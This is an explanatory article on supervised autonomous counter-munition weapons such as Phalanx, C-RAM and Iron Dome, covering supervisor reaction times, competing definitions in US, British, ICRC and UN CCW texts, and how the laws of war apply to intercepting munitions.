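# Legal and Ethical Status of Supervised Autonomous Counter-Munition Systems

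## How counter-munition systems work and what the supervisor does

Counter-munition systems are weapons that detect and destroy incoming missiles, rockets, shells or drones before they hit. Warships carry them as a last line of defence, armies set them up around bases and cities, and some armoured vehicles have small ones. Many attacks arrive faster than a person can approve each shot, so crews can let the machine select and fire on targets by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. This arrangement is usually called supervised autonomy. Navies have had guns capable of it since about 1980, long before diplomats in Geneva took up autonomous weapons in 2014. The dispute is over whether a supervisor who may have a few seconds to object has enough control over the use of force to satisfy the law and ordinary morality.

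On 30 January 2024, at about 11:30 p.m. Sanaa time, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the American destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced the launch and the shootdown and reported no injuries or damage, but did not name the weapon the ship used. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* cites four US officials who said the missile came within a mile of the ship. American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. The crew used the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for very short ranges, for the first time in the campaign. In Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defence official confirmed that the crew had used the gun but declined to explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped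 the missile first. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested to the paper that the missile may have flown too low for the ship to detect it early.

*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of Houthi cruise missiles as around 1,100 km/h, or roughly 300 metres per second. At that speed, a missile one nautical mile away would reach the hull in about six seconds. None of these officials said which mode the gun was in. Automatic fire is a fair guess given the distance, but a sailor may have given the order.

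### From detection to kill assessment

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), trace counter-munition technology to the Mark 56, an automatic air defence system that American engineers invented during the Second World War. They found that radars and computers have improved since, but the operating principle has not changed. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, list four main parts: radars that find and follow the target, a command module that processes the data and plots where to intercept, a launcher or gun, and the missile or bullet that intercepts the target.

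People decide where to put the system and when to switch it on, and while it runs they can watch the display and switch it off. An engagement (firing on one target) starts when the radar detects an object by sending out radio signals and picking up their reflections. The computer then tracks the object with almost no human input, working out its path and speed from successive reflections.

Air defence systems generally identify threats by trajectory and velocity alone, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. The Phalanx computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether it will hit the defended point if it stays on its predicted path, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects that are heading for the ship at a speed between two preset limits, which the crew can adjust by hand. These checks do not establish that the object is a missile, so other fast, inbound objects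 can also pass them.

Crews therefore need other ways to avoid firing at the wrong objects. They can give the system the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft during the operation, which the computer uses to set engagement zones where it is safe to fire. They can also use "identification, friend or foe" equipment, which sends a query to the approaching object. This equipment can positively identify only friends, because an aircraft that does not answer may be hostile or may have no working transponder. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that such equipment is uncommon on close-in guns.

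If several threats appear together, the computer ranks them by rules that people wrote in advance. A close-in gun generally engages the most imminent threat first. Israel's Iron Dome, which fires interceptor missiles at rockets, estimates where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. The system then fires, either on a person's order or by itself. A person can do the most during the event at this step. Finally, the system assesses whether the target has been destroyed, and a supervisor can still prevent further firing. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact sheet describes the Phalanx as the only close-in weapon in service that can perform the whole sequence on its own, from search to kill assessment.

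*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes between control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and control through interaction between person and machine during use. The speed limits and ranking rules belong to the first kind, and the engagement zones and choice of site mostly to the second. Only approving, adjusting or stopping an engagement as it unfolds belongs to the third. People therefore exercise most of their control over a Phalanx in automatic mode before there is a missile to shoot at.

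### Modes of fire and the three loops

Broadly, crews can run these weapons in three ways. In manual mode, a person picks the target and orders the shot, and the machine helps to aim. In the second mode, often called semi-automatic, the computer finds and proposes a target, but a person must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the weapon fires on anything that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it.

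The policy debate has its own vocabulary for this, built on the image of a decision loop. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, define the terms by what the person does about specific targets:

- With a human *in the loop*, a person has decided that this target, or this specific group of targets, is to be engaged. Manual and approve-each-shot operation both fit here.
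- With a human *on the loop*, the machine selects and engages targets that no person has individually chosen, but a person can monitor it and halt it. This is supervised autonomy.
- With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can monitor or halt the selection. Their main example is the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives on enemy radars.

The terms describe a weapon's operating mode rather than the weapon itself. Patriot, an American air and missile defense system, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in an essay for CNAS (2017) that the semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than the previous system and kept the operator firmly in the loop, while the automatic mode was a big jump in automation. A crew can switch between modes as the threat changes.

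Not everyone defines these categories the same way. Bode and Watts, adapting a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, class a system as *on* the loop even when it needs a person's approval before it attacks, provided that the program picked the target. Their reason is that when the system operates at machine speed, the approval step can become a veto with a time limit. The American government, on the other side of the debate, made a related point in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks. It observed that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment".

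The mode determines what happens if the operator does nothing. When each shot needs approval, an operator who is distracted, unsure or too slow leaves the ship undefended against an incoming missile. In automatic mode, the same inaction lets the system fire, even if the object on the radar is an airliner.

The supervisor has limited power in automatic mode. Scharre and Horowitz concede that supervisors may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, but say they can still stop the system before the next one. They also stress that supervisors are on the same ship, vehicle or base as the weapon. Unlike a drone operator on another continent, these supervisors can therefore cut the weapon off physically if the software fails or an attacker gets into it.

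### How much time the supervisor has

Simple arithmetic shows how useful a veto is. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile at 20 km and the gun opens fire at 1.5 km, close to the Phalanx's maximum effective range of 1,486 metres (*Phalanx CIWS*, a Fandom wiki entry). One missile travels at 300 metres per second, about the speed of the one Gravely faced, and a second, supersonic missile travels at 900 metres per second.

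| | 300 m/s | 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to impact when first seen, at 20 km | 67 s | 22 s |
| Time to impact when the gun opens fire, at 1.5 km | 5 s | 1.7 s |
| Time between first sight and opening fire | 62 s | 21 s |

The bottom row shows how much time the supervisor actually has. Sixty-two seconds is enough to look at the track, check it against known flights, ask a colleague and hold fire if something seems wrong. Twenty-one seconds is probably enough for one look and one decision, and the radar needs part of that time to establish a track.

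A supervisor who wants to prevent a wrong kill has to act before the gun fires, because a later veto can hardly save the target. The rounds leave the barrel at about 1,100 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance, the first of them reach the slower missile after about 1.1 seconds and the faster one after about 0.75. Once firing has begun, a veto mainly limits how much more ammunition the gun uses, at 75 rounds a second from a magazine of 1,550.

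The supervisor may have less time than these figures suggest because, as van Tol pointed out in the Gravely case, a ship may see a low-flying missile late. If the first sighting comes at 5 km, the time before firing drops to about 12 seconds for the slow missile and 4 for the fast one. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to the UK Parliament, reports that the Phalanx can track up to six targets at once. If six slow missiles arrived together and were first seen at 20 km, a supervisor would have about ten seconds for each. Most of the American intercepts in the Red Sea up to early 2024 involved one or two targets at a time, Navy Times noted, so that campaign had barely tested how supervisors handle larger groups. Crews have the strongest reason to switch to automatic operation during a saturation attack, one with enough munitions to overwhelm the defence, but this is also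 when a supervisor is least able to examine each target.

### The main families

Ship guns are the clearest case of supervised autonomy. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in 1967, navies wanted defenses that could react faster. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a 20 mm gun with its own radars, on the carrier Coral Sea in 1980. The Dutch Goalkeeper is a 30 mm equivalent, and Russia and China have similar guns. Because these guns are a ship's last defense against a missile, Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that they normally operate with a human on the loop, though they say that information about rules of engagement is scarce.

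Similar systems protect bases on land. American forces in Iraq asked in 2004 for a defence against rockets and mortar shells. This led to C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), which links a land version of the Phalanx to warning sensors and a command system. Germany's MANTIS does a similar job with 35 mm guns. Rounds fired over a base may fall on people, so C-RAM's rounds destroy themselves if they miss. The danger to bystanders is much lower at sea, and *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, from the American research organisation CNA, rates the risk of collateral damage in ships' self-defence as relatively low. C-RAM engages only incoming projectiles, whereas the naval Phalanx can also fire at small boats.

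Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described C-RAM at a 2016 expert meeting, recorded in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). The commander decides when to activate the system, oversees it while it runs and can deactivate it at any time. By Hall's account, it had defeated hundreds of attacks since 2005. Participants asked whether its speed left time for a person to intervene. The reply was that it operated only for limited periods and that nobody had reported any collateral damage in 11 years. That is a good safety record, if it is complete, but it doesn't show whether a person has time to intervene.

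Interceptor missiles reach further, which gives the crew more time. Iron Dome covers a town or a stretch of border, while Patriot and the naval Aegis system can engage aircraft as well as missiles. Crews can choose the operating mode, and Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the choice depends on how imminent the threat is and what else is happening. For Aegis, they report, the fully automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. A longer range also covers more airspace that other aircraft use, and the gravest known errors, which involve Patriot and Aegis, happened in such airspace. More time alone does not prevent these errors. The British Rapier, a shorter-range missile system, needs just six seconds from detection to launch.

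Vehicle protection systems are at the opposite extreme. Israel's Trophy, which is mounted on tanks, uses radar to detect an incoming rocket or missile, calculates whether it will hit, and if so fires a burst of small metal balls at it. Boulanin and Verbruggen looked at 17 such designs and found that each carries out the whole engagement by itself, because there is too little time for a person to authorise or even supervise it. They cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. The crew can shut Trophy down, so a human is formally on the loop, but their only control over any single engagement is having switched the system on. These systems can endanger people nearby, and concern for civilians and friendly troops was one reason the United States had not fielded one by 2017,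 although Israel reportedly used Trophy in Gaza in 2014 without causing civilian casualties.

These guns are now also used against drones. The current Phalanx, Block 1B, has an added camera-type sensor for use against drones, helicopters and small boats, and armies are buying guns specifically to counter drones. Small drones are awkward targets because many of them fly slowly. Bode and Watts cite reports from Libya that drones got past the Russian-made Pantsir-S1 and destroyed some of the launchers. The simplest safeguard, a minimum target speed, also works less well when the targets are slow. A minimum set at missile speed excludes most light aircraft and birds, but it also excludes slow drones. Lowering it lets more aircraft and birds through, so either a better sensor or a person looking at an image has to tell them apart from drones, though a person has longer to look when the drone is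 slow.

### How many states have them

The two figures in common use are 30 and 89, and they count different things.

Scharre and Horowitz published the lower figure in February 2015. They selected 16 systems with a supervised autonomous mode, six for air and missile defence and ten for defending vehicles, and used manufacturers' pages, government documents and press reports to find out which countries had them. They found that at least 30 countries operated or were developing one or more, and that 25 navies had the Phalanx. Their list omits Iron Dome and the Russian S-400, among others, so 30 is a minimum.

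The higher figure comes from SIPRI's dataset of November 2017, also built from open sources. Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type, and vehicle protection systems in 10. Their criteria are broader than those behind the lower figure. They include "semi-automatic" systems and designs as old as the Soviet S-75 of 1957, and they don't require evidence that a country ever lets the weapon fire without approval, so the figure of 89 doesn't show how many states practise supervised autonomy.

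No newer overall count seems to exist. In 2021, Bode and Watts still used the figure of 89, along with a separate 2017 estimate of about 2,000 close-in ship guns in more than 45 states. The totals are probably higher now, because many countries have bought defences against drones and missiles since then.

A better count of equipment would not show which mode each state uses, which matters more. The *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021), which Watts compiled with Bode, covers 28 systems. Watts told Parliament that the brochures and press releases used in such research give a general idea of what a weapon can do, but outsiders cannot use them to verify what part the operator plays in authorising a strike. The mode in use is not public for most of the states on either list, or for Gravely on the night of 30 January.

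## What "automated", "semi-autonomous" and "supervised" mean

People who know which mode a crew is using may still disagree about what to call the weapon. A British officer could call a Phalanx that fires by itself an automated weapon, while an American official would call it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and a Red Cross lawyer would call it an autonomous weapon system. All three would have the facts right, but the labels have consequences. Under US policy, the label determines whether a new gun needs approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials. It also determines which weapons a treaty negotiated in Geneva might one day restrict. A government with a narrow enough definition can say that it owns no autonomous weapons, even if its ships carry guns that fire by themselves.

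### The American directive

The Pentagon has had a formal category for supervised weapons since 2012. The current wording is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, treats it as the first major update of the policy, and Scharre had led the group that drafted the original. A commercial catalogue entry, GlobalSpec's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, lists versions from 2012, 2017 and 2023 and none later. The directive contains three definitions that matter here:

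- An *autonomous* weapon system "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- A *semi-autonomous* weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

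In American usage, a supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon, and having someone watch it does not make it semi-autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops the word "human" before "operator". This changes little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

A semi-autonomous weapon can, by itself, find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. The operator only has to decide which targets to engage. The operator can choose a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

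The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do. It counts a missile battery with both approve-each-shot and automatic modes as autonomous, so a new battery built like Patriot would be an autonomous weapon under American policy even if its crew never switched it to automatic. Under the loop terms, its status would change with the mode in use.

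Autonomous weapons normally need a senior review before formal development and again before they enter service. Each time, two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. But the Pentagon exempts operator-supervised weapons that select and engage materiel targets (objects, as opposed to people) for local defence, provided the purpose is to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board. A Phalanx on a crewed warship fits this description.

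The exemption removes one layer of scrutiny, but the armed services still have to test the weapon under realistic conditions, have lawyers review it and train its operators. Before development and again before fielding, officials must also document why the exemption applies.

The U.S. Department of Defense widened this exemption in its 2023 revision. The 2012 text had limited it to "manned installations" and "manned platforms", and had ruled out "selecting humans as targets". The revision added networked defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the site it protects, and the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles and vessels.

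Both additions weaken the usual reasons for trusting supervised weapons. Scharre and Horowitz stressed the safeguard of a supervisor who can physically cut off the weapon, but a supervisor at the defended base cannot do that to a launcher many miles away. The clause on uncrewed vehicles, as worded, doesn't require a time-critical or saturation attack, so a gun defending an uncrewed boat could qualify even when a person would have plenty of time to decide whether to fire.

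The word "materiel" also seems to extend the exemption to targets that contain people, because a helicopter or an attack boat is an object even with its crew inside.

The Pentagon may revise these rules again. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions as the department puts more AI into weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, issued a corrected memo in November 2026 on reforming its slow approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Guns that shoot down drones around a base are natural candidates for the exemption. Their main remaining approval is the ordinary acquisition process, so speeding it up would matter more for them than for weapons that still face senior review.

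### Three other places to draw the line

The British Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft used a much stricter definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent and work out for themselves how to achieve it. An "automated" system follows preset rules in response to its sensors, so a person who knows the rules can predict its output. A Phalanx is automated under this definition, whether or not a person supervises it, because it compares an object's speed and heading with limits that people have set.

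The British usage reflects a serious idea, that commanders can answer for a machine whose behaviour they can foresee. But a crew can know every rule in the gun's computer and still not foresee what the gun will do, because they do not know what will fly into its radar beam in the next hour. The bar for calling a weapon autonomous is also so high that it excludes nearly every weapon people were arguing about. By 2023 the ministry was telling Parliament that it had no official definition of an autonomous weapon.

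Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, adopted the three loops in 2012. Its categories resemble those of Scharre and Horowitz, except that it also counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. The weapon's status therefore depends partly on the quality of the supervision, which is not true under the British test. The drawback is that nobody can classify a weapon without first settling how much supervision is enough, which is the main point in dispute.

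The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the broadest definition of an autonomous weapon: any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Once a person switches it on, the weapon fires in response to what its sensors detect. The definition can cover simple weapons and weapons with a human supervisor. Existing examples the ICRC has cited include protection systems on tanks and air defence weapons that strike incoming missiles.

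The ICRC does not want to prohibit every weapon its broad definition covers, so the definition is less threatening to navies than it looks. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists missiles first among objects that are military "by nature". The ICRC argues that an autonomous weapon that fires only at such objects is significantly less likely to hit something the law protects.

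### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

The newest definition also has the support of the most governments. It comes from a report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The GGE works under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties. In paragraph 25, the report characterizes these systems as weapons and other technology that, "operating together", can identify, pick and attack a target with fatal results while no operator intervenes. Sub-paragraphs (a) to (c) qualify this characterization.

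The words "capable of" caused some of the hardest arguments. Hours before the adoption, the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, read several understandings into the record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that these words govern everything that follows them. The characterization therefore does not depend on a system's primary function or the purpose behind its design. He added that the group had considered proposals to make it depend on such criteria and had not adopted them.

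China had made one of these proposals four days earlier. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that China wanted to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate said that a system for marking or lighting up targets on a battlefield could, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone, and that it would be absurd to regulate it as a lethal weapon for that reason. In den Bosch replied that armies often use weapons for purposes other than the original one, and gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved to be a superb anti-tank gun. Ireland also called a test based on what a system was designed to do a loophole.

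Counter-munition systems are designed to destroy objects, so the Chinese wording would have excluded nearly all of them. Czechia addressed these weapons more directly, asking the group to avoid any reading that would automatically cover air and missile defences, vehicle protection systems and similar defences that work under strict time limits. The chair's understandings contain no exception for defensive weapons.

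Britain's part in the drafting is curious given its earlier doctrine. When a draft replaced "can" with "operate together to", the British delegate asked to restore "can", and Ireland argued that "to" could imply a test of design and intent. The next morning, according to the United Nations transcript, Israel preferred "to" because it tied the components more clearly to the functions that define the system. The final wording, "capable of", is closer to what Britain and Ireland wanted, and it does not depend on whether a machine understands anyone's intent.

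The phrase "results in loss of life" was a late addition; the opening sentence of an earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), had no such condition. At the end of August 2026, In den Bosch proposed adding "with lethal force" and told delegates there would be no consensus without it. Panama asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon caused a civilian to lose a limb but not their life. Denmark pointed out that the IHL rules on weapons don't use lethality as a criterion.

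Under sub-paragraph (b), a system stays inside the characterization even if its users can also use it without killing anyone. The final phrase therefore doesn't exclude a gun that only shoots at missiles, though it might seem to when read alone. As In den Bosch understood it, the characterization includes any system with the relevant capability.

A Phalanx can fire at small boats and a Patriot battery can fire at aircraft, so both can kill the people in their targets. C-RAM is a harder case because it engages only projectiles, so any deaths would come from falling rounds or debris. The phrase "in a way that results in loss of life" doesn't require the person killed to be the target, so it probably covers C-RAM too, though a state could plausibly argue that it doesn't.

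The last phrase, "without intervention by a human being operating the system", raises the question of whether a supervisor who watches and does nothing has intervened. Under the American directive the answer is no, since it explicitly counts supervised weapons as autonomous. The word "capable" in paragraph 25 leads to the same answer, because a gun in automatic mode would finish the engagement even if its supervisor had left the room.

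Sub-paragraph (c) lets states re-examine the characterization as technology changes, and Cameroon welcomed it for that reason. Turkey used it to place on record that paragraph 25 is descriptive and does not prejudge future understandings. In den Bosch repeatedly called the text a "working characterization", and it has no binding force of its own. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes to the report, some of them fundamental (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

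### What counts as choosing a target

Under sub-paragraph (a), a system meets the characterization even if a person has programmed the set of potential targets or their characteristics. Otherwise a state could argue that the engineers who wrote the Phalanx's firing criteria had already chosen its targets. A system is excluded, however, when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or "specific group of targets", that it will engage.

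Much of the August debate was about the word order of that last phrase. Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh sided with the ICRC in preferring "group of specific targets". Bangladesh feared that the chair's version would let a system choose individual targets from a broad category, whereas the ICRC's wording made clear that a person had chosen each one. Mexico preferred "the specific target or targets". In den Bosch said the order was deliberate, because the word "group" is superfluous if every member has to be a specific target.

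Norway's delegate illustrated the phrase with examples. "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" would count as a specific group because its members share a place and a time. Three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not, and neither would all enemy vehicles. On the final day, In den Bosch recorded a similar understanding. The people responsible must have determined the grouping themselves, for example a particular formation, and the exception does not apply if the system picks its targets from a category or class. This understanding is very close to the Pentagon's definition of a specific target group.

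Delegates also argued about time. Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. In den Bosch therefore suggested that people should have to determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. Singapore objected that nobody can fix the exact moment when a missile or torpedo will strike a moving target, and Britain made the same point about mines and loitering munitions. Israel thought only the choice of target mattered. Other delegations proposed the wording "circumstances of engagement" and "timing of attack". The understandings In den Bosch read out at the end do not mention time.

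This exception could matter a great deal for missile defence, because a raid resembles a convoy. Suppose six missiles appear on a ship's radar, and the supervisor studies the tracks and switches the gun to automatic to engage them. The supervisor has arguably determined a specific group of targets, those six missiles at that place and time. If so, the engagement would fall outside paragraph 25 and would look semi-autonomous in American terms. If the crew had switched to automatic an hour earlier as a precaution, the gun would be selecting targets from the class of fast inbound objects, and paragraph 25 would apply.

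Even if the supervisor has chosen the six as a group, that choice does not limit what the gun shoots at, which weakens this generous reading. The gun will also fire at a seventh object that meets its criteria, even an airliner. The exception therefore fits a missile that homes on one convoy better than it fits a gun in automatic mode.

### Where the weapon ends

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, raised a different problem in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts described components as "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which Sari takes to mean that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, for instance, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch maintained that "operating together" means the same thing in simpler language.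 Sari doubts this because things can operate together much more loosely.

In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one radar may detect the target today and a different one tomorrow, so the parts that make up the weapon change with the situation and may be impossible to list in advance. The word "capable" adds to the difficulty because, read literally, it could cover equipment that merely *could* contribute to finding a target. States might then have to review the legality of such equipment under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Sari finds it unclear whether the drafters meant this.

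Modern air defence, including C-RAM, is a network of this kind, and the American exemption now covers networked defence. If Sari is right, two experts could agree that C-RAM is an autonomous weapon but disagree about whether a radar several kilometres away is part of it.

### Three test cases

The table applies each definition to three cases. A dagger marks an entry inferred from the definition's wording. The other entries follow directly from the definition or from the organisation's own examples.

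| | Interceptor whose operator approves each launch | Phalanx in automatic mode | Vehicle protection system with no time for a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Semi-autonomous; autonomous if it also has an automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised, exempt from senior review† | Autonomous; doubtful whether operator-supervised† |
| British doctrine (2017) | Automated† | Automated† | Automated† |
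| Human Rights Watch (2012) | In the loop | On the loop† | Effectively out of the loop† |
| ICRC | Not autonomous† | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| GGE paragraph 25 (2026) | Outside while a person determines each target† | Inside† | Inside, if its fire can kill† |

The entry for paragraph 25 in the interceptor column is the least certain. A battery with an automatic mode is capable of working alone even while its crew approves every launch. On the chair's reading of "capable", such a battery is always a lethal autonomous weapon system, except in attacks where a person determines the target. Lawyers could also dispute whether approving a target proposed by a computer counts as determining it. Bode and Watts similarly doubt that such approval keeps a person in the loop.

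The definitions differ most over the vehicle protection system. In American policy, an operator-supervised weapon must let its operators step in before damage becomes unacceptable. A tank crew can switch the system off, but only after a first mistaken burst. The system therefore counts as supervised, and is exempt from the senior review, only if the Pentagon regards the harm from one burst as acceptable. Otherwise it is an unsupervised autonomous weapon and needs the review.

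The requirements of IHL apply to an attack whether the weapon used is automated, semi-autonomous or supervised. France's delegate made a similar point during the August debate, saying that systems outside paragraph 25 remain subject to those requirements.

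## How the laws of war apply to shooting down a munition

Most of the IHL rules that protect civilians from weapons apply only to "attacks". These include many of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, according to *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. If shooting down a rocket is an attack, the defenders have to verify the target, weigh the harm that debris may do and try to reduce it; otherwise, their duties are looser.

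### Is an interception an attack?

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any act of violence "against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a crew isn't exempt from the rules just because it was defending itself. In *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System*, a legal study of Iron Dome, Block (2017) starts from Article 49 when judging interceptions. He relies on the ICRC's 1987 commentary, in which "attack" means using armed force to carry out a military operation and is unrelated to aggression.

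The words "against the adversary" are harder to apply. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a hypothetical case about redirected weapons, interprets them as violence directed against the opposing side's military forces. A rocket in flight has already left those forces and has nobody on board, so destroying it hurts no enemy soldier.

Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016), in *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, apply a similar intuition to the question of what counts as a weapon. They imagine a man who raises his baseball bat to block a ball thrown at his head. They argue that the bat does not become a weapon, because he does not use it in a way that could harm the thrower. They conclude that Iron Dome is not a weapon either, and that states need not put it through the legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons.

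Shooting down a munition is probably an attack under the laws of war. It can scatter fragments over people nearby, and it destroys enemy military equipment. Bombing an empty, parked tank is an attack for that second reason, even though it kills nobody, and a missile is still the enemy's equipment after launch. Some newer definitions also depend only on effects. The Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, counts an operation as an attack if its planners can reasonably expect it to injure people or to damage or destroy objects. An interception destroys an object by design. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) concludes that a defender who turns an incoming missile back toward the adversary carries out an attack. That case is easier because the returning missile may kill enemy soldiers, but it shows that a purely reactive measure can qualify.

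Even if Richemond-Barak and Feinberg's argument were right, it would cover few counter-munition systems. They limit it to systems that protect populated areas from indiscriminate fire, and they expressly exclude the Phalanx, air defences designed to intercept aircraft, and Patriot batteries that guard troops.

So an interception is probably an attack. If it were not, the defenders would still owe civilians "constant care" under Article 57(1), which covers military operations generally, and would have duties under Article 58 and human rights law. But the express ban on excessive civilian harm, the rule that matters most to people living where debris falls, would not apply.

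Which rules apply also depends on where the weapon fires. The ICRC notes in its online casebook that Article 49(3) applies the Protocol's civilian-protection rules to air operations that may affect civilians on land. This includes a battery firing above a town. A Phalanx firing over open ocean mostly falls outside these treaty rules and is instead governed by the law of naval warfare, much of which is custom. That law also limits attacks to military objectives, so flying over the Persian Gulf does not remove an airliner's protection.

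### Distinction: easy for missiles, harder for everything else

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use" and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A missile contributes by its nature, because it has no civilian function. Block reaches the same result through Rule 22(a) of a manual on air and missile warfare from HPCR (2014), a Harvard research programme. He reads the rule as making a rocket a legitimate target because it is a weapon.

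Few targets on land are as clearly military as an incoming missile. Before striking a bridge or an apartment block, an attacker has to find out who uses it and for what. A defender only has to establish that the object is a missile, which is difficult because other objects can match the speed and trajectory that the computer is programmed to detect.

An airliner is a civilian object carrying civilians, and Article 52 forbids making it the object of an attack. If a crew honestly and reasonably takes it for a missile, a lawyer would probably not say they chose to attack civilians. The legal argument would then be about Article 57(2)(a)(i), which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. In automatic mode, people do much of that verification beforehand. A crew that set up under an airway and never loaded the civilian flight paths would have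 a poor defence, even if the machine's classification looked reasonable on the screen.

Article 49 refers to violence against "the adversary", and IHL has few rules on how a side treats its own forces. Distinction was written to protect civilians, so if a battery mistakenly shoots down one of its own side's fighters, the consequences are mainly a matter for national military law. Identification equipment therefore helps the crew meet a treaty duty to avoid hitting airliners, but its use in protecting friendly fighters is mostly a matter of military competence.

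Civilian drones are the hardest case to classify. A quadcopter filming a wedding is a civilian object, but the same model becomes a military objective when it carries a grenade or spots for artillery. Under Article 52(3), attackers must presume civilian use when in doubt, but only for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses and schools. It is debatable whether commercial drones still belong in that group in a war where both sides fly thousands of them. Shooting one down by mistake does less harm than shooting down an airliner, because nobody is on board, but it may destroy someone's camera and drop debris on people below.

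### Debris, and what counts as an advantage

Debris from interceptions has killed and injured people. In September 2026, the Saudi civil defence reported that falling pieces of an intercepted Houthi drone had killed a Yemeni and injured two other people in Taif province, according to the Associated Press' *Saudi civil defense says falling debris from intercepted Houthi drone kills 1* (2026). In a similar case in the Aseer region in early October, ballistic missile debris injured one person and damaged a prayer room and several vehicles, according to Xinhua's *1 injured, property damaged by ballistic missile debris* (2026). Gulf Times' *Three injured by falling debris after interception operations* (2026) reports that debris injured three people in Qatar in July after the interception of Iranian attacks. None of these reports identifies the defensive weapon or its operating mode, or estimates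 what would have happened without an interception.

Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Harm from a gun's stray rounds plainly counts. Harm from falling pieces of the enemy's missile should count too, although this is less obvious because the enemy launched it. The defender can expect that intercepting the missile will change where the pieces fall and may kill someone who would otherwise have been safe.

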